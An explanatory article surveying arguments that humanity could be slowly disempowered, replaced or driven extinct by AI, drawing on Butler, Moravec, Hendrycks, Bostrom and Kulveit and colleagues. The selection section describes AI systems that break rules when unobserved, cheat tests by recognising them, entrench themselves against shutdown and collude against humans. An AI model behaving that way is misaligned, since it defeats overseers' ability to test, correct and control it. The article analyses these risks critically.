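# Slow human extinction or replacement by artificial minds: the arguments and how likely they are

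## What slow extinction and replacement by machines would mean

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), slow human extinction is the possibility that humanity dies out over years, decades or centuries because machines have taken over what people used to do. It would not require a war or a coup. A related possibility is that machines become the leading kind of mind on Earth while people live on beside them. The idea goes back at least to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, and the roboticist Hans Moravec took it up in the 1980s, but much of the current debate starts from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. By October 2026 the idea had reached mainstream news, with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* citing a researcher who calls the process "a civilization-scale problem".

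### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Human extinction is the death of every human being, with no biological human descendants left. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a disaster killing billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, and that a population unable to reproduce is not extinct while its last members live. People also live all over the planet and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, so a disaster that wrecked the world economy, or even civilization, would need some further mechanism to kill everyone.

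The clause about descendants is there because a species can also end by evolving into another one. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), does not think it would be concerning in itself if our descendants evolved into a different species.

Many futurists use "extinction" more loosely. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) contrasts a narrow sense, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears, with a broad one, in which "humanity" includes any successors, even entirely nonbiological ones. In the broad sense, the last person could die next century without humanity going extinct, provided that successor minds (artificial minds, or minds copied from human brains) carried civilization on. Two people can therefore both say they oppose human extinction even though one of them looks forward to the end of the species.

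Torres also separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, a distinction that matters most for slow extinction. The process would be terrible if a pandemic killed everyone, but it might involve no suffering or early deaths if everyone freely chose not to have children. In a second paper, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres defends the view that only the process counts, so extinction through such a choice would not be bad. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, whom Torres quotes, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", because of all the people who would then never live.

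Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. According to the review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the philosopher Toby Ord lists three ways to lose that potential: extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. One of Greaves's examples of a permanent dystopia is an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take control of the whole world forever. Humanity would survive under such a regime, but most people would live badly.

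Greaves also argues that human extinction need not be a catastrophe. Humanity will end at some point anyway, if only because the universe will run down, so she counts only premature extinction as catastrophic. And if artificial minds took the place of *Homo sapiens*, that "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view", so long as they were intelligent and sentient, meaning able to have experiences that go well or badly for them. She adds in a footnote that even replacement by machines without any experiences might not be a catastrophe, if they went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. Torres would call a preference for such a future "pro-extinctionism", so the two could agree on all the facts about it and still disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

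### Replacement and disempowerment

Replacement means that artificial minds take over from humans as the leading intelligent beings, whether or not humans survive. Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to command resources and influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even their basic needs.

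*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine what future it lives in. The ability to reset goals matters because it lets people stay in control without supervising everything. They delegate all the time to pilots, doctors and central banks, and remain in charge because they can take the job back. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

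Three imaginary cases show how far these outcomes can separate.

Humans may be alive but powerless. For example, AI systems could draft a country's laws, run its police and choose its investments. Its citizens could be numerous, healthy and richer than their grandparents. They would still vote, but their votes would change nothing important, and no one would know how to make them matter.

Humans could thrive even after artificial minds overtake them. For example, artificial minds might make nearly all the discoveries, run the largest companies and settle other planets, while people govern their own towns, hold secure property and can overrule the machines on any decision that affects their lives. This would be replacement, but it would be hard to call it a disaster.

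Humans may also die out and leave no successor. For example, an engineered virus could kill everyone while machines still depend on human technicians. The power stations would stop soon afterwards, and any artificial minds would stop running too.

### Abrupt takeover and the gradual path

Most writing about AI and extinction has been about an abrupt takeover, in which AI systems deliberately seize control within a short time. The takeover is usually by a superintelligence, an AI that is better than the best humans at virtually every mental task, and is usually explained by poor alignment. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people want. A badly aligned superintelligence might remove people because they could switch it off, or because it had other uses for their resources. Torres, who is sceptical of the scenario, sketches a typical version in which the machine works out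 a physics that no human could understand and everyone on Earth is dead within a week.

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence as machines replace people in the economy, culture and government, without a coordinated seizure of power. For example, a company might let an AI system pick its suppliers because the system picks better, a ministry might let one draft its regulations, and a lonely person might find one easier company than the neighbours. Each choice makes sense to whoever makes it, and each could be undone on its own. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that humanity can lose control through the accumulation of many such local and often rational delegations.

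Slow extinction or replacement could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as to AI systems. A market or a state is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, and it can gradually become less aligned even while every AI system within it follows instructions.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a path that is partly gradual and partly abrupt. It calls the conventional picture "decisive" and contrasts it with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse. Gradual disempowerment does not require a sudden collapse, and people might live comfortably throughout it.

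"Gradual" here means that no single act is decisive, and it implies little about how long the process would take. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, expects that if humanity cedes control piece by piece, it will most probably do so in the 2030s, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. Extinction through low birth rates would be far slower. Torres reports that estimates of the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to last range from 150 to 40,000 people. If every generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would take about eighteen generations, or about five centuries, to fall below 40,000.

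The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in 2002 that an ending of this sort might take a long time to play out, but that choices in the near term decide whether it begins. Some older definitions don't fit this well. Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and the moment at which humanity failed. On a gradual path there may be a point after which recovery is impossible, but people alive at the time might not recognise it, and it may not coincide with any event that a historian could date.

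The distinction also affects how to estimate the total risk. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total probability of an existential outcome between outcomes that involve a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI and outcomes that don't, such as gradual disempowerment. Anyone who estimates only the chance of a catastrophe is in effect assigning zero probability to the second group.

### The chain of claims

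An argument that machines will slowly bring about human extinction has to establish five things.

1. Capability: machines become able to do nearly everything people do.
2. Adoption: people and institutions actually use them in place of people.
3. Loss of influence: as a result, human control over resources and decisions falls.
4. No reversal: nobody stops the fall or undoes it later.
5. Extinction: the number of living humans then goes to zero.

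Each claim can be true while the next is false. Societies might build machines that could do every job but reserve some jobs for people. They might automate nearly all work but keep firm political control over the result. They might lose control but live on indefinitely, like the well-off citizens in the imaginary country above. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step in such a sequence is not evidence for the whole sequence. Even if each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, all five together would have only about a 33 percent chance. At 50 percent each, the chance would be about 3 percent.

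Those sums are only an illustration, and they treat the final claim as a single step when the literature offers several ways of getting there:

- Loss of food, land or energy: machines outbid people for what they need to live, or the economy stops supplying it.
- Too few births: fertility stays below replacement fertility, the roughly 2.1 births per woman at which a population keeps its size in the long run.
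- Conversion: people turn themselves or their children into something that is no longer human.
- Late violence: machines, or states that run on them, kill people who can no longer resist.

Closing off one of these routes would leave the others open. They could also combine, for example if a population already shrinking from too few births lost its farmland.

Whether conversion counts as extinction depends on the definition. Torres counts the biomedical redesign of the species into a "posthuman" one as a way of going extinct. Redesigned people would still be biological descendants, however, so on the stricter definition only a complete move into artificial minds would end humanity. Late violence may look like an abrupt takeover, but it begins after people have already lost their power, so it is not needed to take that power from them.

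### Where the positions divide

Butler, Moravec and later writers who expect machines to win by natural selection rely mainly on adoption. Whoever turns down the better machine loses out to whoever accepts it, so eventually nearly everyone accepts it. The argument that institutions will stop needing people concerns the loss of influence, because governments and markets that no longer depend on human work would have less reason to respond to human wishes. The argument that people will stop having children leads almost directly to extinction. It requires very little loss of influence, but it does require a failure to reverse the trend, because a society that still governed itself could try to raise its birth rate.

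Another group accepts much of the chain and welcomes the outcome. Successionism is the view that replacement by worthy artificial minds would be good, even if humans died out. It rests on the value judgment that such successors would be worth having. A milder proposal is a handover, in which humans deliberately give AI lasting authority over the direction of society and live on under it. Its supporters want humans to lose influence, or at least consent to it, and are counting on humans to survive.

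The argument fails if any one of its links breaks, and sceptics attack different links. Some doubt that the machines will be capable enough. Others doubt that people would accept the rest without resisting. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues model only the feedback that makes matters worse, and so depict a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects conflict over AI to begin well before the machines are dominant, which would cast doubt on the adoption of AI as well as on the claim that nobody reverses the decline. Still others grant that humanity may lose its power but deny that it would die out as a result. Their case depends largely on whether anyone would go on feeding and housing people whose work had no market value.

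## The view that machines will win by natural selection

Natural selection does not need genes. If a population's members differ, new members resemble old ones, and some kinds leave more copies than others, the population will shift towards the kinds that leave more. Several writers have applied this reasoning to machines and concluded that people will be the weaker competitor. They disagree about what will then happen to people, but most do not predict extinction.

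### Butler's mechanical kingdom

People began comparing machines to species almost as soon as Darwin's theory appeared. According to the history *Babbage Meets Darwin*, the botanist Asa Gray published perhaps the first such comparison in 1860, when he imagined a boat giving rise to other boats. Three years later, Samuel Butler turned the comparison into a forecast in *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published it as a letter to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius.

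Butler classed machines as a kingdom of their own, alongside plants and animals, with the lever as their earliest ancestor. He saw signs of descent throughout this kingdom. Watches had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe was a rudimentary organ, left over from a broad flat base that had once kept the hot bowl off the table. He thought "subservience to the use of man" did for machines what natural selection did for living things. People kept improving the designs that served them, and in the process gave machines more and more power to regulate themselves, so Butler concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

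Butler expected the machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, not to kill them. He thought people would probably live better than they did then. The machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed and repair them and to build the next generation. Butler saw that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. He thought that day was very remote, although he noted that machinery already helped to make machinery. He ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, people are already slaves.

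It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant the letter. He rewrote it in 1865 and worked it into *Erewhon*, an 1872 satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its advanced machines for fear that they would replace people. Some reviewers thought the machine chapters were making fun of Darwin. Butler denied this in the second preface and hinted that his target was the "specious misuse of analogy" in another book, which he declined to name. His own letter is open to the same criticism, because a pipe can have something like a rudimentary organ without competing with anybody for food.

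### Moravec's timetable

Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, added a timeline and an account of the economy to the argument. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) compared the circuits of the human retina with computer-vision programs that do similar work. He estimated that matching the retina would take a billion calculations a second and, by scaling up, that matching the whole brain would take ten trillion. Since computing power had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, he expected hardware to catch up with the brain in less than fifty years. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), a shorter version of the same account, describes four generations of general-purpose robots.

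| Generation | Dates | Million instructions a second | Comparable brain | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Moving around and handling everyday objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating an action before trying it |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

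The early dates were wrong, since general-purpose robots were not working in ordinary homes by 2010. But the rest of the scenario depends more on the order of events than on their dates.

First, robots take over farming and manufacturing, and almost everyone makes a living by serving or amusing other people. Moravec argued that entertainers can buy food today because farm and factory workers spend part of their wages on entertainment. Robots don't buy entertainment, so once they have replaced those workers, money flows into the basic industries and doesn't come back out. In the extreme case, warehouses fill up with goods that nobody can afford. The owners of the robots would still spend their dividends, but Moravec doubted that a voting majority would agree to depend on a small class of hereditary capitalists.

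He expected them to vote themselves an income instead. In the United States, the government could tax robot companies, pay out the money through Social Security, and gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth". Everyone could also retire under a proposal Moravec mentions from the early 1980s, in which James Albus, an automation specialist at the National Bureau of Standards, suggested giving all citizens shares in trusts that own automated industries.

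By about 2050, in this scenario, human customers and voters keep the machines under control. Companies earn their money from human customers, so human tastes decide which machines survive, much as in Butler's account. Only humans can vote, so they write the tax code and the company law, which engineers build into the motives of the machines that run the companies. Further clauses require law-abiding companies to suppress any that go rogue. Moravec noticed weak points in these controls. Communities that tax too heavily drive their companies away, and companies come to understand their customers so well that they can steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers".

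In Moravec's scenario, the controls fail in space after 2100. High taxes and the need for enormous experiments push the companies' research divisions out to the asteroids, where sunlight is plentiful and the vacuum doesn't harm electronics. Some of the parent companies go bankrupt, leaving their divisions with no customers or taxes, and these divisions redesign themselves without consulting voters. People who have converted themselves into robots join them, because Earth would permit full conversion only to those who give up their legal status as humans and leave. Moravec calls both groups "Exes". They trade, merge and divide, and some may grow to the size of planets. An Ex that falls behind its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and another Ex then uses its matter and energy for its own goals.

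This competition eventually reaches ordinary people. Moravec, who was happy to think of robots as humanity's children, writes that being eaten may be routine for humans who "dally too long on slow Earth". This is the closest he comes to predicting extinction. He compares these people to newly hatched turtles running for the sea under swooping birds, so he may have meant mainly those who leave late, not those who stay. He had also suggested that the companies' policing duties might extend to defending the planet against threats from the rest of the solar system, and he never explains how that defence would fail. Presumably the defenders would fall behind and eventually lose, because he expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's "tame economy".

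### Selection among AI systems

The modern version needs no asteroids. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to companies, armies and private users choosing software. He relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970:

- Variation: individuals differ. A bank, an air force and a teenager want different things from an AI system, so many kinds will exist at once.
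- Retention, or inheritance: new versions resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse code, data and designs, and AI systems can imitate each other.
- Differential fitness: some kinds spread faster than others. Users prefer the cheaper or more accurate system, and competitors copy it.

Hendrycks ties these conditions to an equation that George Price published in 1970, which makes no reference to genes. If z is a trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w, then from one generation to the next the average of z changes by

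Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The first term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second depends on how the copies differ from their originals. Suppose half of all AI systems break rules when nobody is looking, and each of these leaves 1.2 copies for every one that a rule-following system leaves. After one round of copying, about 54.5 percent will be rule-breakers. After ten rounds, 86 percent will be. Developers can counteract this through the second term. If they found and corrected one in twelve rule-breaking copies in every round, the share would stay at half.

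Hendrycks expects "selfish" traits to spread, in the biologist's sense of the word. A selfish system behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. Under this definition, even an AI system that does a job well and leaves a person unemployed is often behaving selfishly. To see why such traits might spread, suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the options of the first and some illegal ones, so it will tend to do better. A system built into a power grid or someone's private life is also harder to switch off than one that stands alone, so it is more likely to survive.

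Evolution has also produced generosity. Vampire bats feed companions who have found no blood that night, and worker ants labour for a colony without having young. Hendrycks concludes that the same mechanisms would mostly make machines generous to each other rather than to people. Returning favours is worthwhile only while both sides have something to offer, which is why people cooperate with other people but rarely with ravens. Evolution also favours helping relatives, and humans are not closely related to any AI system.

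This could happen quickly, because a human generation takes decades and a generation of software might take minutes. Hendrycks expects AI systems to become something like an invasive species, with people as a "displaced, second-class species". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument more briefly and warns that AI systems could become embedded in society and extend their influence in ways people cannot reverse.

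Hendrycks writes that natural selection is assured once the basic conditions hold, so the only open question is how strong it will be. That is true but less alarming than it sounds, because the conditions also hold for many things that nobody expects to displace humanity, including his own examples of car designs, musical genres and political parties. He says AI is different because car designs don't act on their own, political parties can't exist without people, and most other organisms compete with people very little. The argument therefore depends on AI systems becoming independent agents that use the same resources as people and can do without them, none of which Lewontin's conditions establish.

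His evidence that competition is already making AI less safe has a similar limit. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue ran on explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves, performed far better, and worked in ways that nobody fully understood. This is good evidence that developers will give up understanding for performance, but weaker evidence that the resulting systems will be selfish, since a system can behave well even if nobody understands how it works.

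### Winners without inner lives

Competition might also leave the winners without consciousness. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) imagines a world of uploads, which are human minds copied into software. An upload can save effort by renting modules to do its arithmetic, put its thoughts into words, and eventually make its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient, and over time they lose out to the rest. The end result could be a brilliant and wealthy civilization in which nobody is conscious, which Bostrom calls "an uninhabited society". He thinks replacing biological humans with machines would make no fundamental moral difference, but he objects to this outcome because the machines are not conscious.

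In his second scenario the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. Music, jokes and sport may have spread among humans partly because, like a peacock's tail, they advertise qualities that are hard to fake. Future minds might instead hire an auditor to certify those qualities. These minds might also be poor. Average incomes have risen over the past two centuries because economies have grown faster than populations, but uploads could double their numbers in days, faster than any economy could grow. Incomes would then fall until further copying became unaffordable.

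Bostrom argues only that both outcomes are possible, without predicting either or giving a probability. That is enough for his purpose, which is to undermine the belief that evolution will keep producing things worth having because it has led to consciousness and culture so far. The scenarios are most troubling for successionists, since the process that selects the successors may not favor valuable ones.

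### A shrinking share of a growing total

Bostrom also distinguishes two meanings of being outcompeted. A species may lose its resources to a rival until it dies out, as usually happens in nature, or it may survive indefinitely, perhaps without falling in number, while its share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps shrinking.

Suppose that machines run 1 percent of the world's resources and people run the rest, and that machine-run resources grow by 20 percent a year and human-run resources by 3 percent. The ratio of machine-run to human-run resources then grows by a factor of 1.20/1.03, or about 1.165, every year. Machines reach half of all resources when this ratio has risen from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.165, or about 30 years. Going from half to 99 percent takes another 30.

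| Year | Human-run resources | Machine-run resources | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 240 | 237 | 50% |
| 60 | 583 | 56,300 | 99% |

If machine-run resources keep growing faster than other resources, even slightly, machines will eventually control most of the total. If machine-run resources grew by only 5 percent a year, machines would need about 240 years to control half.

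But human-run resources grow throughout. After 60 years people have almost six times as much as they started with, even though their share has fallen to 1 percent. If the human population stayed the same size, the average person would be much richer than today. *Gradual Disempowerment* would call this relative disempowerment, and the calculation doesn't show it becoming absolute.

Extinction requires a further premise, possibly that people and machines compete for something whose total cannot grow, such as land or the sunlight that reaches Earth. People can live well on 1 percent of a much larger economy, but most of them would starve if they had only 1 percent of today's farmland. The growth rates make such competition more plausible, because machine-run resources would have to multiply more than 56,000-fold in 60 years. That growth would either slow, move into space as Moravec expected,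 or run into the limits of the planet people live on.

Theft is another possibility, since Bostrom doubts that the slower-growing side could stop its competitors from seizing its property in the long run, whether by force or by getting governments to pass laws that favour them. Even without theft, he would consider the outcome a disaster, because minds without worthwhile lives would be using resources that could have supported better lives.

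Even a little redistribution could keep people's share of resources from shrinking toward zero. Suppose people collected 1 percent of machine-run resources each year, and everything they held still grew at 3 percent. Their share would level off at about 6 percent, because the yearly payment would grow along with the machines' resources. Moravec's pension is a payment of this kind. A stable share depends less on growth rates than on whether people can keep collecting the payment.

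### Developers as breeders

Butler's letter already contains the most obvious objection. If usefulness to people determines which machines survive, selection should make machines ever more useful to people, just as it turned wolves into sheepdogs. AI developers have more control than dog breeders because they can inspect, edit and retrain what they make, as well as choose which versions to copy.

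Hendrycks replies that developers are less free than they look. A company that picks the safer system over the more profitable one loses customers to a company that doesn't, so developers mostly choose what competition rewards. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development is already natural selection. He adds that people may choose too late, because replacing a system that a society has come to depend on is about as practical as switching off the internet to design a more secure one.

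He also points out that developers can select only on the behaviour they see. Volkswagen installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests, so the tests favoured cars built to pass them over cars that polluted less. An AI system that recognises when it is being tested could also pass by behaving differently during the test, and repeated testing would then favour systems that are better at cheating undetected.

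This last reply is the strongest. The reply about competition is weaker, because customers compete too, and they have good reason to avoid an agent that cheats its owner. But they may well buy one that cheats other people on its owner's behalf. A world full of such agents could be very unpleasant, but humans would still own them and some people would benefit. Hidden misbehaviour could take control away from even the owners, because people can't select against behaviour they don't detect. Butler thought human selection was the faster force and natural selection "slower but even surer". If he was right, developers have to keep watching for hidden misbehaviour for as long as the machines exist, because a trait that evades them even once could then spread.

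### A single dominant power

Competition ends if one rival wins outright or if all of them submit to a common authority. Bostrom thinks only such an authority could control evolution in the long run. He calls it a singleton: a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligence, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that everyone shares and enforces. It could tax efficient but mindless systems instead of banning them, and use the money to support minds with lives worth living.

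He thinks a single country could not do this for long, because the tax would slow its growth and it would fall behind countries without one. He also does not think it would be enough to prevent new kinds of mind from arising. Perfect copying could eliminate random mutation, but minds would still change as they learned, matured and combined with each other, and a society that stopped all of this change would be static.

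Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could halt selection, but he thinks it highly improbable that one well-meaning laboratory will dominate. He proposes a looser arrangement, a "Leviathan" of cooperating AI systems and humans that would act together against any system that tried to seize power. It would work only if no single member was stronger than all the rest combined, and its AI members might collude against the humans.

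The evolutionary argument would fail if one power became dominant enough to end the competition, but humans would not necessarily be safe. A dictator or a badly aligned superintelligence would end the competition as effectively as a world democracy. People who expect one AI system to pull far ahead of the others therefore have little reason to fear slow replacement by selection, and more reason to fear an abrupt takeover.

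### Old species beside new ones

Newer species do not generally wipe out older ones. Bacteria, ferns and horseshoe crabs existed long before mammals and still do. A newcomer mostly threatens species that live off the same things it does, and machines and people may want different things. Moravec himself expected automated factories to move to places too hot, dry, poisonous or remote for humans, and then to leave the planet. Bostrom observes that intelligent competitors, unlike plants and most animals, can also negotiate. Some of the weaker party could join the winning side early in return for a permanent guarantee of safety. He thinks many minds of the kind he fears would be harmless or even useful to people, as long as they stayed out of the niches that people need.

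Hendrycks answers with the example of gorillas, which are at risk of extinction because their needs conflict with human goals, even though most people have no wish to harm them. The old lineages that have done best alongside humans tend to be small, fast-breeding and undemanding. People are large, take about two decades to raise, and need farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures, so in these respects they are more like gorillas than bacteria. But unlike gorillas, people would enter the competition with property rights and votes, and they would own nearly everything, including the machines.

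## The view that institutions will stop needing people

Property and votes protect people only while courts, companies and governments honour them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well partly because none of them can run without people. AI could end that dependence by taking over the work, and institutions might then stop honouring people's property and votes.

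### Explicit and implicit control

The argument rests on a distinction between explicit and implicit control. People exercise explicit control when they deliberately steer an institution, such as by voting or by buying from one company instead of another. They have implicit control because the institution depends on their work, taxes and service. A government that lets its population starve loses taxpayers and soldiers, so it has a reason to prevent famine even if nobody can vote it out.

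Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 90 of them from taxes on people's work. Closing its universities would save 5 units a year but eventually make people 20 percent less productive. The government would lose 18 units of tax to save 5, so even a selfish government would keep the universities open. Now suppose people's work brings in only 5 of the 100 units and automated companies pay the rest. Closing the universities would then cost 1 unit and save 5, and the only obstacles would be voters or the government's own goodwill.

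Kulveit and colleagues set out their case in six claims:

1. Large social systems such as governments and economies mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on course through explicit action and through the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
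4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several drift together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The first four claims explain how people might lose influence, and the fifth explains why they might not win it back. The sixth is the largest step in the argument, from losing influence to possibly losing food and shelter, and the summary's only support for it is that human flourishing takes substantial resources. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say only that extinction is a plausible result.

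No society has ever been able to do without its people, so history offers no direct test of this view. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even governments that seized property, revoked rights and organised genocide still needed people, and that this need left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, said "Life can only get so bad when you're needed" in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice.

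Life can get very bad even where institutions still need people. Duvenaud cites North Korea as a place where people have almost no say over their government. That government needs its workers and soldiers, yet most of them live badly. He thinks Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best recipe for growth. If so, the need for people's skill and initiative protected them more than the need for their labour as such. That protection could weaken as soon as machines took over skilled work, even if plenty of manual jobs remained.

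### The economy

People do most of the work today and buy most of the economy's final goods and services. They spend their wages on things they want, so companies make money by supplying those things. Workers can also strike or refuse to do what they find repugnant.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people plenty of others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly everything, including decisions about what to make and where to invest. A company can copy a trained AI system thousands of times in a day, while a new worker takes about two decades to raise and educate. Investors who see this coming have less reason to pay for human skills, which makes people even less competitive. Duvenaud expects these investors to ask why they are funding universities.

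Economists often reply that a person is always worth employing at some wage. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but points out that employers also have to supervise employees, wait for them and correct their work. Few employers would want a 12-year-old, for example, even at a dollar an hour. Once machines were clearly better at surgery, a hospital that let a human operate would look irresponsible, even to people who wanted humans to keep their jobs. Economists disagree about how far wages would fall.

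*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent machines. The AI may distort the values that a team's work expresses. If such teams still win because they are faster, important work will drift away from human values while people are nominally doing it.

Relative disempowerment could feel like an economic boom. Goods would be cheap, growth would be fast, and the average person might be richer than almost anyone is today. But much of the growth would come from automated companies supplying each other, which Andrew Critch calls a "production web". Human customers would account for too little of the demand to direct that growth.

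The loss would become absolute if machines bid up the price of something people can't live without. Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period first, until the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy runs short. He imagines ten or a hundred people living on an acre whose sunlight and power could run millions of virtual minds instead. The rest of society might come to see these people as "criminally decadent". A land tax based on what machines could earn from the acre would force them out without anyone having to attack them, much as property taxes now push some older people out of houses that have become too big for them.

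One objection is that if people own the machines, they should receive the profits. Duvenaud responds by pointing to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but still missed most of the new wealth. By his account, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. This is a good precedent for relative disempowerment but not for extinction, since many of those families lived comfortably for generations afterwards. Duvenaud admits that he has no decisive argument against people collecting some small rent forever.

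### Culture

Culture here means the beliefs, stories, customs and art that people pass on to each other. It has always depended on living people, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting both violence and sex. The example fits loosely, because only the sect's spiritual elite had to give up sex, and a crusade and the Inquisition destroyed the movement.

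Duvenaud thinks this filter has already weakened, because societies are richer and increasingly share one global culture. AI could weaken it much further. Machines could make culture and pass it on to each other, and that culture could last whether or not it was good for people. People would also pick up more of their beliefs from machines by spending so much time talking to them.

Companies face clear commercial pressure to use AI. An AI companion is never tired or busy, and a studio can generate a hundred versions of a song and keep the one that holds listeners longest. Short online videos already illustrate the fourth of the six claims. Many viewers regret the hours they spend watching them, and the makers know it, but a maker who switches to something more worthwhile loses viewers. Giving every maker a loyal AI assistant wouldn't change that incentive, and the assistants would probably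 produce more effective clickbait.

Under relative disempowerment, people would have more music, stories and company than ever, but machines would increasingly decide what was worth believing or admiring. Under absolute disempowerment, culture would work against people's basic interests. Kulveit and colleagues note that ideologies have driven people to murder and suicide before, but always in societies that still needed some people to survive. Duvenaud describes a less violent possibility, in which favouring humans over machines is seen as a prejudice called speciesism and arguing for it becomes in effect illegal. In *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, a December 2025 podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, he also discusses why aligning AI with humanity might become unpopular.

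Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, thought the argument about culture was the most original of the three and perhaps the hardest to understand. It also has the least evidence. The clickbait example involves people exploiting other people's weaknesses, so it is weak evidence that machines would develop a culture hostile to humans. AI developers also write documents describing the values they want their systems to express, so people still have a direct way to influence what machines pass on. Duvenaud expects major political fights over these documents and wants people to treat them as seriously as national constitutions.

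### The state

States depend on people for tax revenue, administration, soldiers and police. AI could supply all of these. The loss of human soldiers may matter most, because they can refuse orders. Today, someone who declares himself president on the radio still has to convince the army, and anyone who doubts him can call a soldier and ask. Duvenaud says that with a robot army, whoever had administrator access could take over without convincing anyone.

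Rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other natural resources, are the closest existing examples of states that don't need their people's work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that in three of them, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, most citizens live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens are much better off and receive extensive public services, though they have little say over their rulers. Those two countries look more like cases of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment.

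Rivalry between countries would push governments to automate. If machines supplied the research and the weapons, a country would no longer become stronger by educating its citizens or sharing power with them. Duvenaud thinks countries that still gave people a meaningful part in decisions would probably be at a disadvantage. He also expects politics to become less stable, because people whose only income was a state payment would have a strong reason to campaign full time for a bigger one. Governments would face constant pressure unless they found a way to restrain the campaigners.

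Under relative disempowerment, elections could continue and public services could be better than ever. But laws might be so long and change so quickly that no legislator could follow them without AI, and electing a different party would make very little difference. Under absolute disempowerment, the state could take people's homes or stop their payments, and they would have nothing to withhold in response.

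### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could use one system to defend themselves in another, such as by voting to tax the machines if wages collapsed. They argue that power in one system can be used to gain power in the rest.

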